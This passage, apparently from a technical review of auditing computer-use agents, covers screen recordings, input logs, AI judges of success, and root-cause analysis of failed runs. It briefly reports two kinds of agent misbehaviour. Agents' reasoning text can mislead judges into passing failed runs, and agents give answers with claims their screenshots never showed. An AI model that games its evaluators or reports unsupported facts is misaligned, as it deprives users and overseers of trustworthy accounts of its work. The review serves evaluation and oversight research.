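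For each step, a language model receives the screenshot before the action, the action itself and a screenshot taken three seconds afterwards. If the action was a click, software draws a red circle at its location on the first image. It also adds an enlarged crop of the area around the pointer from the second image. The model then lists the changes the action caused. It is instructed to ignore unrelated changes, such as those to the clock, and never to assume an action succeeded without clear evidence in the screenshots. The finished narrative contains these lists in order, along with the first and last screenshots of the run.

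In one experiment, an agent attempted each of 361 desktop tasks ten times, and a judge chose one attempt per task. The chosen attempts succeeded in 60.2% of tasks when the judge had narratives, 56.8% when it had a separate caption for each screenshot, and 56.0% when it had only screenshots. The screenshot result may be lower partly because the judge received only about five screenshots from each attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that it helps to describe transitions instead of single states. But the narratives also drew on the agent's actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from describing transitions.

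Narratives can also introduce errors. In another test, the researchers examined 12 of the judge's bad choices and traced 8 to mistakes in the narratives. In one, the task was to make a photo's colours more vivid. The screen showed a setting of −17.0, but the narrative gave it as 17.0, so a failure looked like a success. A reviewer who read only the narrative couldn't have caught this, so each statement in an audit should link to the frames that support it.

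The other 4 cases involved agents that could also edit files by running code. Code can do a lot of work in one step with little visible on screen, so it produces a short narrative. The judge tended to prefer attempts with fuller accounts of clicks and typing.

This method requires the action as an input, and an outside auditor may not have it. The auditor could supply an inverse dynamics model's best guess instead, but a red circle labelled "Click" would give the language model no indication that the click was a guess. The language model might then write a confident account of what a click did when no click took place.

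*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that an auditor could adapt more safely. For each step, the system writes one entry describing the change between the screenshots before and after the action, and another that uses the logged coordinates, such as "click 128, 453", to name the element the agent hit. An auditor with only a recording could write the first entry and replace the second with a list of possible inputs. For the reply to Maria, the entry might read: "The reply box closed and 'Message sent' appeared. The pointer was on Send. This fits a click on Send, but the frames don't rule out Ctrl+Enter."

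### A separate input log

An auditor who controls the machine can avoid most of this guesswork by logging mouse and keyboard events while recording the screen. Pillai and colleagues did this on a virtual machine to get the correct answers for their benchmark, recording the screen at ten frames a second. They then matched each input with the last frame before a one-second window around it and the first frame after that window. An agent can issue several inputs within one second, so an auditor would often need shorter windows.

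Once its clock is aligned with the recording's, an input log shows actions such as pressing Ctrl+S or clicking "Pay" twice. It also helps identify changes the program made by itself. If an email appears and the log contains no input from the preceding minute, the agent probably didn't make it appear using the mouse or keyboard.

An auditor still needs the recording to interpret the log. A click at (727, 341) means little until the auditor sees what was there, and the same keys can have different effects in different contexts. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give the example of Shift+H, which types a capital H in a text field but jumps to a heading when a screen reader is running. Even with a complete log, software can misstate what an input did. When they used software to label 2,342 logged actions by function, consequence and method, its labels agreed with those of human annotators for 77.3%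 to 87.3% of actions, depending on the field.

The log also doesn't show the clipboard's contents or who was using the mouse. If a person took over for a minute to solve a login problem, their clicks may look just like the agent's. The auditor should therefore keep people off the machine during a test, or note exactly when someone steps in.

For a hosted agent, only the vendor can keep such a log. Even a local log can miss what an agent does through scripts, browser commands or page structure. Investigators of a past incident will have a log only if someone started one before the run.

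## Experiments on judging success from screenshots and video

An auditor who can't tell whether the agent clicked Send or pressed Ctrl+Enter may be able to tell whether it answered Maria. Several experiments measure how often such judgments are correct. A judge, usually an AI model that accepts images, receives the user's instruction and a record of the run, then decides whether the agent succeeded. The record can be one screenshot, all the screenshots, or all the screenshots with the agent's actions and reasoning. Unlike the Judge in SpecOps, these judges don't receive results from environment probes, so they can't see what is in the sent-mail folder unless the agent opened it.

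Most of the researchers train agents and need an inexpensive way to score thousands of runs. They therefore calculate precision and recall for successes, whereas the SpecOps study calculates them for bugs. Precision here is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. An auditor usually worries most about failed runs that the judge passes, and a judge with high recall can still pass many failed runs.

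### One final screenshot

In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five models only the instruction and the final screenshot. Each model labeled the task "done" or "not done" and gave a confidence level. The tasks came from three benchmarks: macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena, and OSWorld, which they used for Linux. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the benchmark's verdict on 89% of macOSWorld tasks, 75% of Windows Agent Arena tasks and 79% of OSWorld tasks. GPT-4o matched it on 91%, 71% and 77%. Three small open models matched it on 82% to 87% of macOSWorld tasks and 66% to 73% of tasks in the other two benchmarks.

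These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report which agents produced the runs or how many runs succeeded. If the agents failed three quarters of the Windows tasks, a program that always answered "not done" would match Claude's 75%.

The benchmarks' verdicts can also be wrong. They usually come from scripts that check the result against fixed rules, and a script may reject a valid answer its author didn't foresee. Wan and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex judge about 1,000 runs from another benchmark, and it disagreed with the script on 71. A person who rechecked those 71 runs blind agreed with Codex more often than with the script.

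Sumyk and Kosovan also measured calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. An auditor could then accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. The measure they used is the Brier score,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability of success that the judge stated for run i, and yᵢ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o scored 0.091 and Claude 0.099, while the open models scored between 0.142 and 0.167.

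Those good scores don't fit well with the other figures. If a judge answers "done" whenever p is above 0.5, every wrong verdict adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. Claude was wrong on a quarter of the Windows tasks, so given its Brier score, its average confidence in those wrong verdicts can't have been above 63%. If so, an auditor could have spotted most of the errors by their low confidence. However, Sumyk and Kosovan give the standard deviation of the squared errors as 0.007, and a judge with that error rate and Brier score must have one more than ten times as large. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the calibration results are weak evidence.

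A second judge is another possible safeguard. Cohen's kappa between Claude and GPT-4o was 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena. If each answered "done" half the time, they agreed on 83 runs in 100. Claude was wrong on 25 of those 100 and GPT-4o on 29, yet they differed on only 17, so they must both have been wrong on 18 or 19. GPT-4o's disagreement would have flagged only 6 or 7 of Claude's 25 errors. Sumyk and Kosovan sensibly suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the final screenshot isn't enough, but agreement between two models is poor evidence that they are right.

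All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models read screenshots better. The closest newer results come from a 2026 comparison that gave judges the last screenshot and a short list of actions. Those results are no more encouraging, although the judges were small open models.

### The whole series of screenshots

When an agent is asked to reply to an email, the final screenshot may show an ordinary inbox whether or not it sent the reply. Earlier screenshots can show the reply box and the "Message sent" notice. *CUARewardBench* tests judges on the whole series of screenshots, using 272 desktop runs by seven agents. Human annotators decided that 139 of the runs had succeeded and 133 had failed.

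The best of seven judges, an open model called GLM-4.5V, was right on 80% or 82% of the runs, depending on the wording of its instructions. The wording affected the kind of mistakes it made much more than its accuracy. With lenient instructions, it passed 93% of the successful runs and 29% of the failed ones. With stricter instructions, which also asked it to look for redundant steps and the first error, those figures fell to 77% and 16%. The stricter version would be better for most audits.

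The team then examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes under the strict instructions:

- In 19, the judge read the screen correctly but reasoned badly. In one case it confirmed that the agent had set the decimal separator to a comma, then talked itself out of that conclusion.
- In 16, it misread an image. An agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice.
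- In 9, it inferred the wrong action from consecutive screenshots, for example by missing a click on "OK".
- In 8, it didn't know the software. Asked to enlarge the text on the screen, an agent magnified the whole screen, and the judge accepted this.
- In 1, the screenshots lacked the evidence. The agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, and the file size never appeared.

On this sample, reading the existing images better would have helped a judge far more than having extra evidence. But the sample may understate how much the screen doesn't show. The runs had fewer than 25 steps and came from an existing collection, so the annotators could have missed faults that left no trace in the recorded files.

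The most useful result for an auditor came from combining judges and allowing no answer when they disagreed. The team used three verdicts, two from GLM-4.5V with different instructions and one from another open model, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. The published rates imply that they agreed on 178 of the 272 runs and were right on 163 of those (92%). Of the 15 errors, 9 were failed runs that all three marked as successful. A person would have to review the other 94 runs, which is a lot of work in a large audit but may be acceptable in a small one.

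### ExeVRM, a judge trained on keyframes

The judges described so far were general models or models trained mainly for other work, except for one small open judge in *CUARewardBench* that did worse than the base model it was trained from. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, ExeVRM, on a large set of recordings. (The lead author is not the Song of *Watch and Learn*.) ExeVRM receives the instruction and a series of keyframes, but no actions or reasoning text, so its evidence is close to what an outside auditor would have. Each keyframe is the screenshot taken after one action, and software joins the keyframes into a video at one frame per second. The video is a slide show of up to 100 screenshots and doesn't show what happened between them.

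High-resolution frames take up so much memory that a long run wouldn't fit on the team's hardware, so ExeVRM discards parts of the images that carry little information. An image encoder first divides each frame into patches and represents each patch as a vector, or list of numbers. Two rules then determine which patches the judge receives.

Spatial pruning works within one frame. The software links neighbouring patches if the distance between their vectors is below 0.3, then removes any linked group of more than 40 patches. In a mail program, this would remove a large blank area and keep the Send button.

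For each position in the frame, temporal pruning keeps the patch from the first frame as a reference and drops later patches that are almost identical to it (cosine similarity above 0.9999). When a patch differs by more than that, the software keeps it and makes it the new reference. During a slow fade, the software therefore eventually keeps a patch that shows the change, as a change-triggered recorder would.

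A patch must survive both rules, which could cause trouble when something disappears. If the agent deletes a page of text, the blank area left behind is new, so temporal pruning keeps it, but it is also large and uniform, so spatial pruning may remove it. The judge would then have to infer the deletion from the missing patches. In tests on the smaller of two versions of ExeVRM, accuracy was 80.3% with temporal pruning alone, 77.6% with spatial pruning alone and 80.1% with both. On 50 frames, using both took about 50 gibibytes of memory, compared with 68 for temporal pruning alone. This saving made it practical to train on frames 720 pixels high. The larger version was right in 84.7% of cases at that resolution and 81.5% at 360 pixels, presumably because small text is easier to read at the higher resolution.

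Song and colleagues tested the judges on ExeVR-Bench, a set of 789 cases, half of them successes. The larger ExeVRM reached 84.7% accuracy, with 82.9% precision and 87.7% recall. ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro reached 80.3% accuracy, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, reached 75.0%. ExeVRM also marks when a run first went wrong, which is harder than deciding whether it succeeded.

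About 190 of the cases are real attempts by agents at ten OSWorld tasks. The other 600 come from collections of demonstrations, nearly all of which succeeded, so the team had to create failures. The team showed GPT-5.2 a recording and asked for a plausible instruction that the recording didn't fulfil. For example, a recording of someone replying to Maria might be paired with an instruction to forward her message to a colleague, and the pair would count as a failed run.

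A mismatch like that is a different kind of problem from a real failure, and may be easier or harder to spot. A real agent usually attempts the right task and gets a detail wrong, as with the unfinished strike-through. On the real attempts, ExeVRM and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.5%, and Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1%. ExeVRM's whole advantage over GPT-5.2 comes from the three groups with invented instructions, where it leads by 9 to 14.5 percentage points.

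Even there, it isn't clear that ExeVRM is better at catching failures. The human demonstrations on Ubuntu included 100 successes and 100 failures. ExeVRM accepted 84 of the successes, while GPT-5.2 accepted only 59. But based on the published precision and recall, ExeVRM caught 84 of the failures and GPT-5.2 caught about 89. Training had mostly taught ExeVRM to stop rejecting successful runs. That helps someone who needs successful runs to train an agent, but not an auditor worried about undetected failures. Across the whole benchmark, ExeVRM accepted about 18% of the failed runs.

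ExeVRM also requires the boundaries between actions, because the team cut the keyframes from action logs. An auditor of a closed product may have only screenshots that were captured when the screen changed. These can include several images of one action, such as when a page loads in stages, and none of a click that changed nothing. ExeVR-Bench contains no such recordings, so its accuracy figures may not apply to them.

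### Video against a few screenshots

Song and colleagues conclude that dense video works better than a few screenshots. They compare ExeVRM with earlier methods that give a judge the last screenshot, or the first and last, along with a list of actions. The larger ExeVRM scored 84.0% on the Ubuntu demonstrations and 89.0% on Mac and Windows runs. A judge built on Qwen3-VL 8B, given the first and last screenshots and detailed actions, scored 58.5% and 78.2% respectively.

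This comparison changes the training as well as the evidence. ExeVRM is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training on recordings similar to those in the test, while the judge with two screenshots is the ordinary model. The fairer comparison is with the ordinary model on the video, which scored 69.0% on Ubuntu and 66.5% on Mac and Windows. That is about 10 points better than with two screenshots in one group and 12 points worse in the other.

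The test cases don't match either. The share of successes in a test follows from a judge's accuracy A, precision P and recall R:

share of successes = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

This gives a success share of 50% for both groups in the video results, and about 45% for Ubuntu and 75% for Mac and Windows in the screenshot results. A program that always answered "success" would score about 75% on the Mac and Windows test, so the 78.2% is much less impressive than it looks.

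One way to correct for this is to average the share of successes the judge accepted and the share of failures it rejected. The table gives this average, calculated from the published figures. A judge that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Evidence and judge | Qwen3-VL 4B: Ubuntu | 4B: Mac and Windows | Qwen3-VL 8B: Ubuntu | 8B: Mac and Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and short action list, untrained | 59% | 65% | 56% | 60% |
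| First and last screenshots and detailed actions, untrained | 59% | 70% | 59% | 76% |
| Keyframe video, untrained | 72.5% | 74.5% | 69% | 66.5% |
| Keyframe video, trained (ExeVRM) | 81% | 90% | 84% | 89% |

After the correction, video does better than the first and last screenshots in three of the four comparisons and clearly worse in the fourth. The correction doesn't account for difficulty, which may also differ between the two sets of cases. The evidence favours more images, but less strongly than the original comparison suggests. Training accounts for a large part of ExeVRM's lead.

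Two other methods in the comparison gave the untrained models every keyframe at 360 pixels, and most of their scores were close to 50%. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that judges need video, but those methods used the same sequence of images as ExeVRM, at a smaller size and with different instructions. ExeVRM still reached 81.5% across the benchmark when the team trained it on 360-pixel frames, so low resolution alone can't explain the poor results.

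More images can make a judge less accurate. In a separate experiment, Wan and colleagues always included the decisive screenshot and then added others from the same run. The judge's F1 score fell as they added more. Meaningless images that took up the same space did not lower the score, so similar screenshots seem to distract the judge. An auditor with hundreds of screenshots may do better to find the few that matter and ask about those one at a time.

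Researchers could measure what the extra images contribute by training the same judge three times on the same runs, once with only the last keyframe, once with the first and last, and once with all of them. The result would be far more relevant to audits if the runs included real agent failures.

### Whether the agent saw the evidence for its answer

Some agents finish with an answer instead of a changed file or a sent message. The answer may sound right even though the agent never looked it up. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. It replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but that statement appeared nowhere in its screenshots, which showed only a page of search results on loosely related subjects, such as "Diabetes Burnout".

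The benchmark has 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent must check to give a reliable answer. If a user asks for compact furniture for occasional guests, for example, the agent should have seen that the item can serve as a bed and suits a small room. The list doesn't prescribe a particular product or route through the site. When two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, the lists required equivalent evidence in 48.

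For each run, an AI judge then checks whether the answer completes the task. If it does, the judge checks whether the required facts appeared in the screenshots and, if they did, whether the screenshots support every main claim in the answer. The table combines the English and Korean results for three commercial models that the team ran in its own browser harness.

| Model operating the browser | Answer completed the task | Required facts also appeared | All main claims also supported |
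|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 83% | 70% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini's answer completed the task in 183 cases. In 28 of them, some of the required facts never appeared, and in another 48, the facts appeared but the answer went beyond them. A reviewer who read only the final answers would have missed all 76 problems. Three people reviewed 27 runs that the judge had marked as missing required facts, and all three agreed that evidence was missing in 25.

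An auditor of a closed product could use this method, because the judge works from screenshots and the final answer and doesn't treat actions or reasoning text as evidence. But a fact's absence from the screenshots shows that the agent didn't see it only if the screenshots include everything the agent received. Nam and colleagues' agents also got a text description of each page, which could have contained facts that weren't visible in the screenshots. If it did, the judge would wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't seen those facts. With a commercial browser agent that reads page structure, the auditor may not know how often this happens.

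A fact's presence on the screen does not prove that the agent used it, because the model may have known the answer from training and happened to open a page that contains it. The screenshots can show that the evidence was available to the agent, which is often all a client needs to know.

The judge is also deliberately strict. If an answer recommends a recipe as easy but the site shows only its title and rating, the judge marks the claim as unsupported. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalise answers that combine the page's content with common sense. Some of the 48 answers that went beyond the evidence may therefore be harmless.

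The judge first writes down the text and important visual details from each screenshot, then uses those notes to decide whether the run succeeded. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run. When the same model received the images directly, agreement fell to between 58% and 72%. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that a judge does badly with many similar images at once.

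However, notes can leave out relevant details. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge couldn't confirm it because the notes didn't mention the detail. In another, the judges disagreed about what evidence was enough. One model and the human annotator accepted a page of search results, while two other models required the city's own page of alerts. An auditor should set such standards before the review, because they can't be determined from the recording.

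### Adding the agent's actions and reasoning

An auditor who is offered a vendor's action log will want to know how much it would improve the verdicts. Wan and colleagues recently tested this with SeekJudge, whose text entries for each step describe the screen change and the element the agent hit. They removed each kind of entry in turn and had the judge decide from what was left.

The test used CUAStepBench, a set of 278 tasks across 177 applications. The team chose runs whose outcomes were unclear from the screenshots, so scores are lower than on other benchmarks. The judge's F1 score for whole runs was 72.6 with both kinds of entry, 72.3 without the entries on actions, and 67.1 without the entries on screen changes. The judge was slightly better at finding wrong steps without the entries on actions, scoring 40.1 against 38.7 with them.

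On these runs, the action entries added almost nothing to a good description of the screen changes. With 278 runs, a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance, and the result comes from one pair of models. The judge without action entries still benefited from the action log, which determined where each step began and ended. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a judge would do with a recording alone.

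Action records should help most where the judge misreads what happened between two images. Such misreadings caused 9 of the 53 errors in *CUARewardBench*. The paper suggests marking the position of each click on the screenshots.

Letting SeekJudge return to a screenshot of its choice and ask a specific question about it helped more, raising its F1 score from 72.6 to 74.9. On the same runs, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 77.9 and a human expert scored 82.2. About a fifth of the runs the expert passed had failed, according to the benchmark's labels. Codex passed fewer failed runs, which made up about 13% of those it accepted, but it also rejected 30% of the successful runs. An auditor should not treat a verdict on hard cases like these as settled, whether it comes from a person or a current model.

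*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's reasoning text can mislead judges into passing a failed run even when the screenshots contradict the text. An auditor who receives such text should have the judge reach a verdict from the screenshots first, then use the reasoning only to look for explanations.

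## Studies of failed runs: finding the root cause

A client who wants a failure fixed needs to know the root cause, which is the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. The root cause can come long before the symptom. If an agent opens the wrong email at step 3 and accepts the wrong meeting at step 12, a screenshot of the accepted meeting shows only the symptom.

### A procedure for one failed run

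An auditor can look for the root cause in five steps:

1. Build a timeline. List each visible change with its time, add any input log or probe results, and mark the gaps in the recording.
2. Find the first departure from a workable path. Start at the failure and work backwards, asking whether each step introduced the error or inherited it. A slow route is still workable if it could have led to the right result.
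3. List the rival causes of that departure, including faults in the application, the network and the test itself.
4. Look for frames that would differ between the rivals.
5. Repeat the run with one condition changed, chosen so that the rivals predict different results.

An auditor who skips the third step is likely to settle on the first explanation that fits. Most recordings fit several.

### A constructed example: two lamps instead of one

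In an invented case, a user tells an agent, "Order one desk lamp for the room with two desks." The confirmation page shows two lamps. The auditor has a continuous screen recording but no action log or internal trace.

Working backwards, the auditor finds two lamps on the payment page and two in the basket. On the product page, the basket counter starts at 0, so the basket held no lamps from earlier. The run therefore went wrong when the agent added the lamp. There are three possible explanations for the second lamp. One action may have produced a double click, and the shop added a lamp for each click. The page may have updated late, so the agent thought its first click had failed and clicked again. Or the agent may have chosen a quantity of two.

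| What to look for | Double click | Late page update | Deliberate choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity field before the first click | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Add to basket" button | Darkens twice within a fraction of a second | Darkens twice, seconds apart | Darkens once |
| Basket counter at the second click | 0 or 1 | Still 0 | No second click |

The auditor can tell from one frame of the quantity field whether the choice was deliberate, but needs the time between the clicks to distinguish the other two explanations. If the button darkens twice within 0.15 seconds, the agent almost certainly had no time to take a new screenshot and react to it. If the clicks are four seconds apart and the counter still shows 0 in between, a late update is the better explanation.

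Screenshots taken every two seconds could miss both clicks and show only a counter that goes from 0 to 2. The video may not show the clicks either if the shop's button looks the same when pressed. The auditor could then slow down the browser's connection and repeat the task in a test account, stopping before payment. If late updates cause the double orders, a slower connection should produce more of them.

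Suppose the video shows the agent opening the quantity menu and choosing 2. The agent may have misread the instruction, taking "two desks" to mean two lamps. It may instead have understood that the user wanted one lamp, added a second to qualify for free delivery, and forgotten to remove it before paying, which is a planning error. The two recordings can be identical because the screen doesn't show how the model interpreted the task.

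A re-run can help here too, if the auditor chooses the change carefully. Making delivery free for any order, while keeping the original wording, is more informative than changing the wording. If the agent still buys two lamps, the delivery explanation loses most of its support. Changing the wording to "Order one desk lamp" should make a misreading rarer, but it might also discourage the free-delivery plan, so an improvement would fit both explanations.

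One re-run proves little, because agents vary from run to run. Suppose the agent buys two lamps in 30% of runs. Even if the change makes no difference, the next three runs will all be correct 0.7³ = 34% of the time, while the next nine will all be correct only 4% of the time. The auditor also has to repeat the original task several times, because one failure isn't enough to estimate the failure rate.

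### Comparing runs of the same task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's success varies across repeated attempts at the same OSWorld task. One agent running GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%.

The researchers also changed one condition at a time and measured the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three of its runs. Making the instructions more explicit raised that share from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. Ambiguous instructions therefore cause some failures that might otherwise look like poor planning. However, the clarified instructions drew on the benchmark's grading scripts, and an auditor may not have an equally precise account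 of what the user wanted.

Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, and Kimi's barely changed. A re-run on a slightly different desktop therefore changes more than the one condition the auditor meant to test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the randomness from three open models' choice of words, which made two of them more reliable and one less reliable. Users of a closed product usually have no setting for this.

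When some runs of a task succeed and others fail, the auditor can compare them to find where they diverge. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this comparison to diagnose failures and then edits the agent's harness. The system runs each task three times and lines up the model's text, the actions and the screenshots before and after each step. One pair of runs matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

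This comparison needs at least one success, but only 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, produced both a failure and a full or partial success in three runs. The first visible difference may also be harmless, since Yang and colleagues found that clocks, notifications and cursor animations differed even between fresh starts of the same task.

With one of the tested models, the edited harness improved the score on unseen tasks by 10.2 percentage points. The gain fell to 4.4 points when the system had only one run per task, and to 1.5 points without visual evidence. These figures measure how well the repairs worked, not how often the diagnoses were right. The single-run version also had less data for deciding which edits to keep. Still, the large loss without images suggests that text and action records are a poor substitute for them.

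An auditor with failures from many different tasks can group them by screen. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) did this for eight agents on three Android apps and three websites. It treated two screens as the same state if they served the same purpose, such as buying an item, even if they looked different. On average, 60.4% of failures occurred in 20% of the states. This is probably partly because agents visited some states more often than others. In three of the six apps and sites, the busiest quarter of states accounted for about half of all steps. An auditor should therefore compare states by failure rate as well as by number of failures.

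Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents extra guidance only at the states where they often failed, which raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 points, whereas guidance at every state lowered it by 3.2 points. An auditor can use their method to decide which screens to examine first, but only if someone has marked each step as right or wrong. The method also doesn't identify why an agent failed on a particular screen.

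### Root causes labelled by people

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 204 failed OSWorld runs and labelled the root cause of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 144 of the runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each. Two researchers examined every run, working backwards from the failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error. They then assigned that error one of 30 subtypes in five categories.

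| Category | What went wrong | Runs | Most common subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent misunderstood what was visible | 36 | Misjudging what the content meant for the task (14) |
| Grounding and interaction | It chose the right operation but carried it out wrongly | 25 | Wrong target (21) |
| Task reasoning and control | It chose or kept to a bad plan | 110 | Missing, wrong or misordered subgoals (23) |
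| External or system | The environment or the benchmark got in the way | 13 | Faulty task or grading (10) |
| Others | None of the above | 20 | Attempting an impossible task (20) |

Before discussing their answers, the two researchers agreed on the step in 85.8% of runs, on the category in 94.6% and on the subtype in 85.8%. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers could see a program's proposed diagnosis while they worked.

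The researchers could also read the agent's actions and reasoning. In one run, the agent had to draw a line chart. At step 21 it wrote that "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the dialog showed "Points Only" highlighted, and the finished chart had no lines. The researchers labelled this a misrecognition. From a recording alone, an auditor could find the same step and recommend the same correction, but couldn't tell whether the agent misread the dialog, forgot that the chart needed lines, or never checked the setting.

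Eight of the 30 subtypes, including timing faults and distraction by pop-ups, had no examples. Such faults may not be rare elsewhere. Many of the OSWorld tasks use locally installed programs, such as LibreOffice, which don't have to wait for a remote server as a web shop does.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a program could find the causes. Their program, CUADebugger, chooses which steps to inspect and, for each one, receives the action, the reasoning, any error message and the screenshots from before and after. The baseline gave the same model the whole text record at once, with only the last few screenshots. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debugging model, CUADebugger correctly identified both the step and the subtype in 28 of the 144 Claude runs (19.4%), compared with 16 (11.1%) for the baseline.

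CUADebugger found the exact step in 29.2% of these runs and came within two steps in 47.9%. It named the right category in 53.5%, barely more than the 52.8% it would have scored by always choosing task reasoning and control, which accounted for 76 of the 144 failures. Newer models may do better. CUADebugger could also read the action trace, so these results are not evidence of what it could do with a recording alone.

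The team then restarted Claude just before the step that the human labels marked as the root cause. Claude completed 13.9% of the failed tasks when it had only the history of the first attempt, and 29.9% when it also had CUADebugger's diagnosis and notes from earlier cases. The guided runs also received a description of the screen and suggested click coordinates after every action, which may explain part of the improvement.

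A successful re-run is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct, since advice can help even if it misses the root cause. When CUADebugger chose the restart point itself, without the notes, Claude still completed 28.5% of the tasks, although the program had identified the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs.

The original error disappeared in 67 of the 144 guided runs, but Claude completed only 43 tasks, so at least 24 runs avoided that error and still failed. A run can contain several errors, each enough to make it fail. An auditor who finds one should say that it would have caused the failure, but be more cautious about claiming that the run would have succeeded without it.

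Zhang and colleagues had Gemini go through the same failures in four different orders, creating its own failure subtypes each time. No subtype name appeared in more than one of the resulting lists. Auditors who want to compare products should settle on one list of causes before they begin.

### Continuous video on real phones

CUADebugger used still images from before and after each action. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added continuous video. Its benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps on physical Android phones. Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short instruction and once with detailed steps, for 3,718 runs in total.

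The recording is made with scrcpy, a program that shows and records a phone's display on a computer. It starts before the agent's first decision and ends after the run. The harness logs the time of every action, so software can cut the video into one clip per step. An AI evaluator then compares each clip and action with a map of the app's screens and the workable routes between them. It labels the step as on the path, stagnant, a deviation or a recovery.

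For GraceBench, Zhang and colleagues recorded video to capture loading, pop-ups, animations and changing content, which the agent's before-and-after screenshots can miss. But they don't compare their labels with labels made from the screenshots alone, so GraceBench doesn't show how many of these events the screenshots missed or how often seeing them changed a diagnosis.

Its results show that 663 of the 1,294 successful runs (51.2%) contained at least one deviation or loop, which can't be seen from the verdict of success alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 63.9% with either kind of instruction. But with detailed instructions, it returned to the path after only 56% of its deviations, the lowest rate of the eleven models. It also deviated less often than most, and its deviations may have been harder to recover from.

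The second step of the procedure needs care, because these figures show that the first departure often isn't the root cause. Agents in successful runs also left the path and came back. In another 1,301 runs, the agent recovered from every deviation, but only 408 of those runs (31%) completed the task. An auditor who stops at the first deviation may blame the failure on one that the agent had already corrected.

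A departure from the map isn't always an error either, because the map doesn't include everything an app can do. An auditor without a map can do the task by hand a few times and record the routes that work, but will probably miss some.

To check the labels, people reviewed 3,487 steps without seeing the evaluator's answers. For each step, they saw the action and five frames: before it, at its start, just after it, during the response and once the screen had settled. Their labels agreed well with the evaluator's (Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.87), so five frames around each action are a reasonable format for a human reviewer. However, the team chose the frames using the action log, and reviewers judged whether a step was a deviation, not what caused it.

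### Faults between the model and the screen

Sometimes the model's request is reasonable but the harness carries it out wrongly. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 40 open-source agents. From about 2,000 issue reports they kept 208 candidates, half of which were still open. They turned the open ones into 62 tasks and ran each task 20 times.

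The team kept screen recordings, DOM snapshots, prompts, action logs, tool calls and tool results from the runs' roughly 3,000 interactions between agents and their environments. They confirmed 99 of the 208 candidate causes, accepting a cause only when several kinds of evidence pointed to the same mistake. They then searched the other agents for each of those mistakes and reproduced 335 failures in all. In 119 of them, the agent did the wrong thing without a crash or error.

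Shao and colleagues don't report which record each diagnosis depended on, but their examples allow a rough match.

| What went wrong | What a recording would show | What would establish the cause |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager met a human-verification test and carried on | The test, followed by useless actions | Usually the recording alone |
| UI-TARS-desktop tried to click Send, but its own transparent status window received the click | An unsent message, with the status window over the button | The click's coordinates and the window that received it |
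| LaVague rejected a usable control because something covered its centre | A visible control that the agent never clicked | Page structure and the tool's error message |
| autoMate turned a 200-pixel scroll into one of 500 pixels | The page moving past the target | The model's request beside the executed scroll |
| cua reported success before the screen had updated | A late update, perhaps after the agent's next move | The time of the tool's reply and the agent's own screenshot |
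| browser-use-typescript put over 530,000 tokens (units of text) into a prompt with a limit of 128,000 | An agent that stops | The prompt or the model's error message |
| desktop-agent took its own Escape key press for the user's signal to stop | An agent that stops | An input log that gives the source of each key press |

The scrolling fault would mislead an auditor most easily. On the screen, the agent appears to have misjudged the distance, with no sign that the model asked for a shorter scroll. A buyer may not care, because the product scrolled too far either way. But the vendor would waste time retraining a model when the fault was in a few lines of code.

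Taking screenshots can cause failures too. In the agent computer_use_ootb, taking a screenshot closed a dropdown menu before the agent could choose an option, so the agent kept reopening the menu. A continuous recording would show the menu closing each time, but an auditor would need to know when the agent took its screenshots to connect the two.

### Causes the screen can identify, narrow down or not reach

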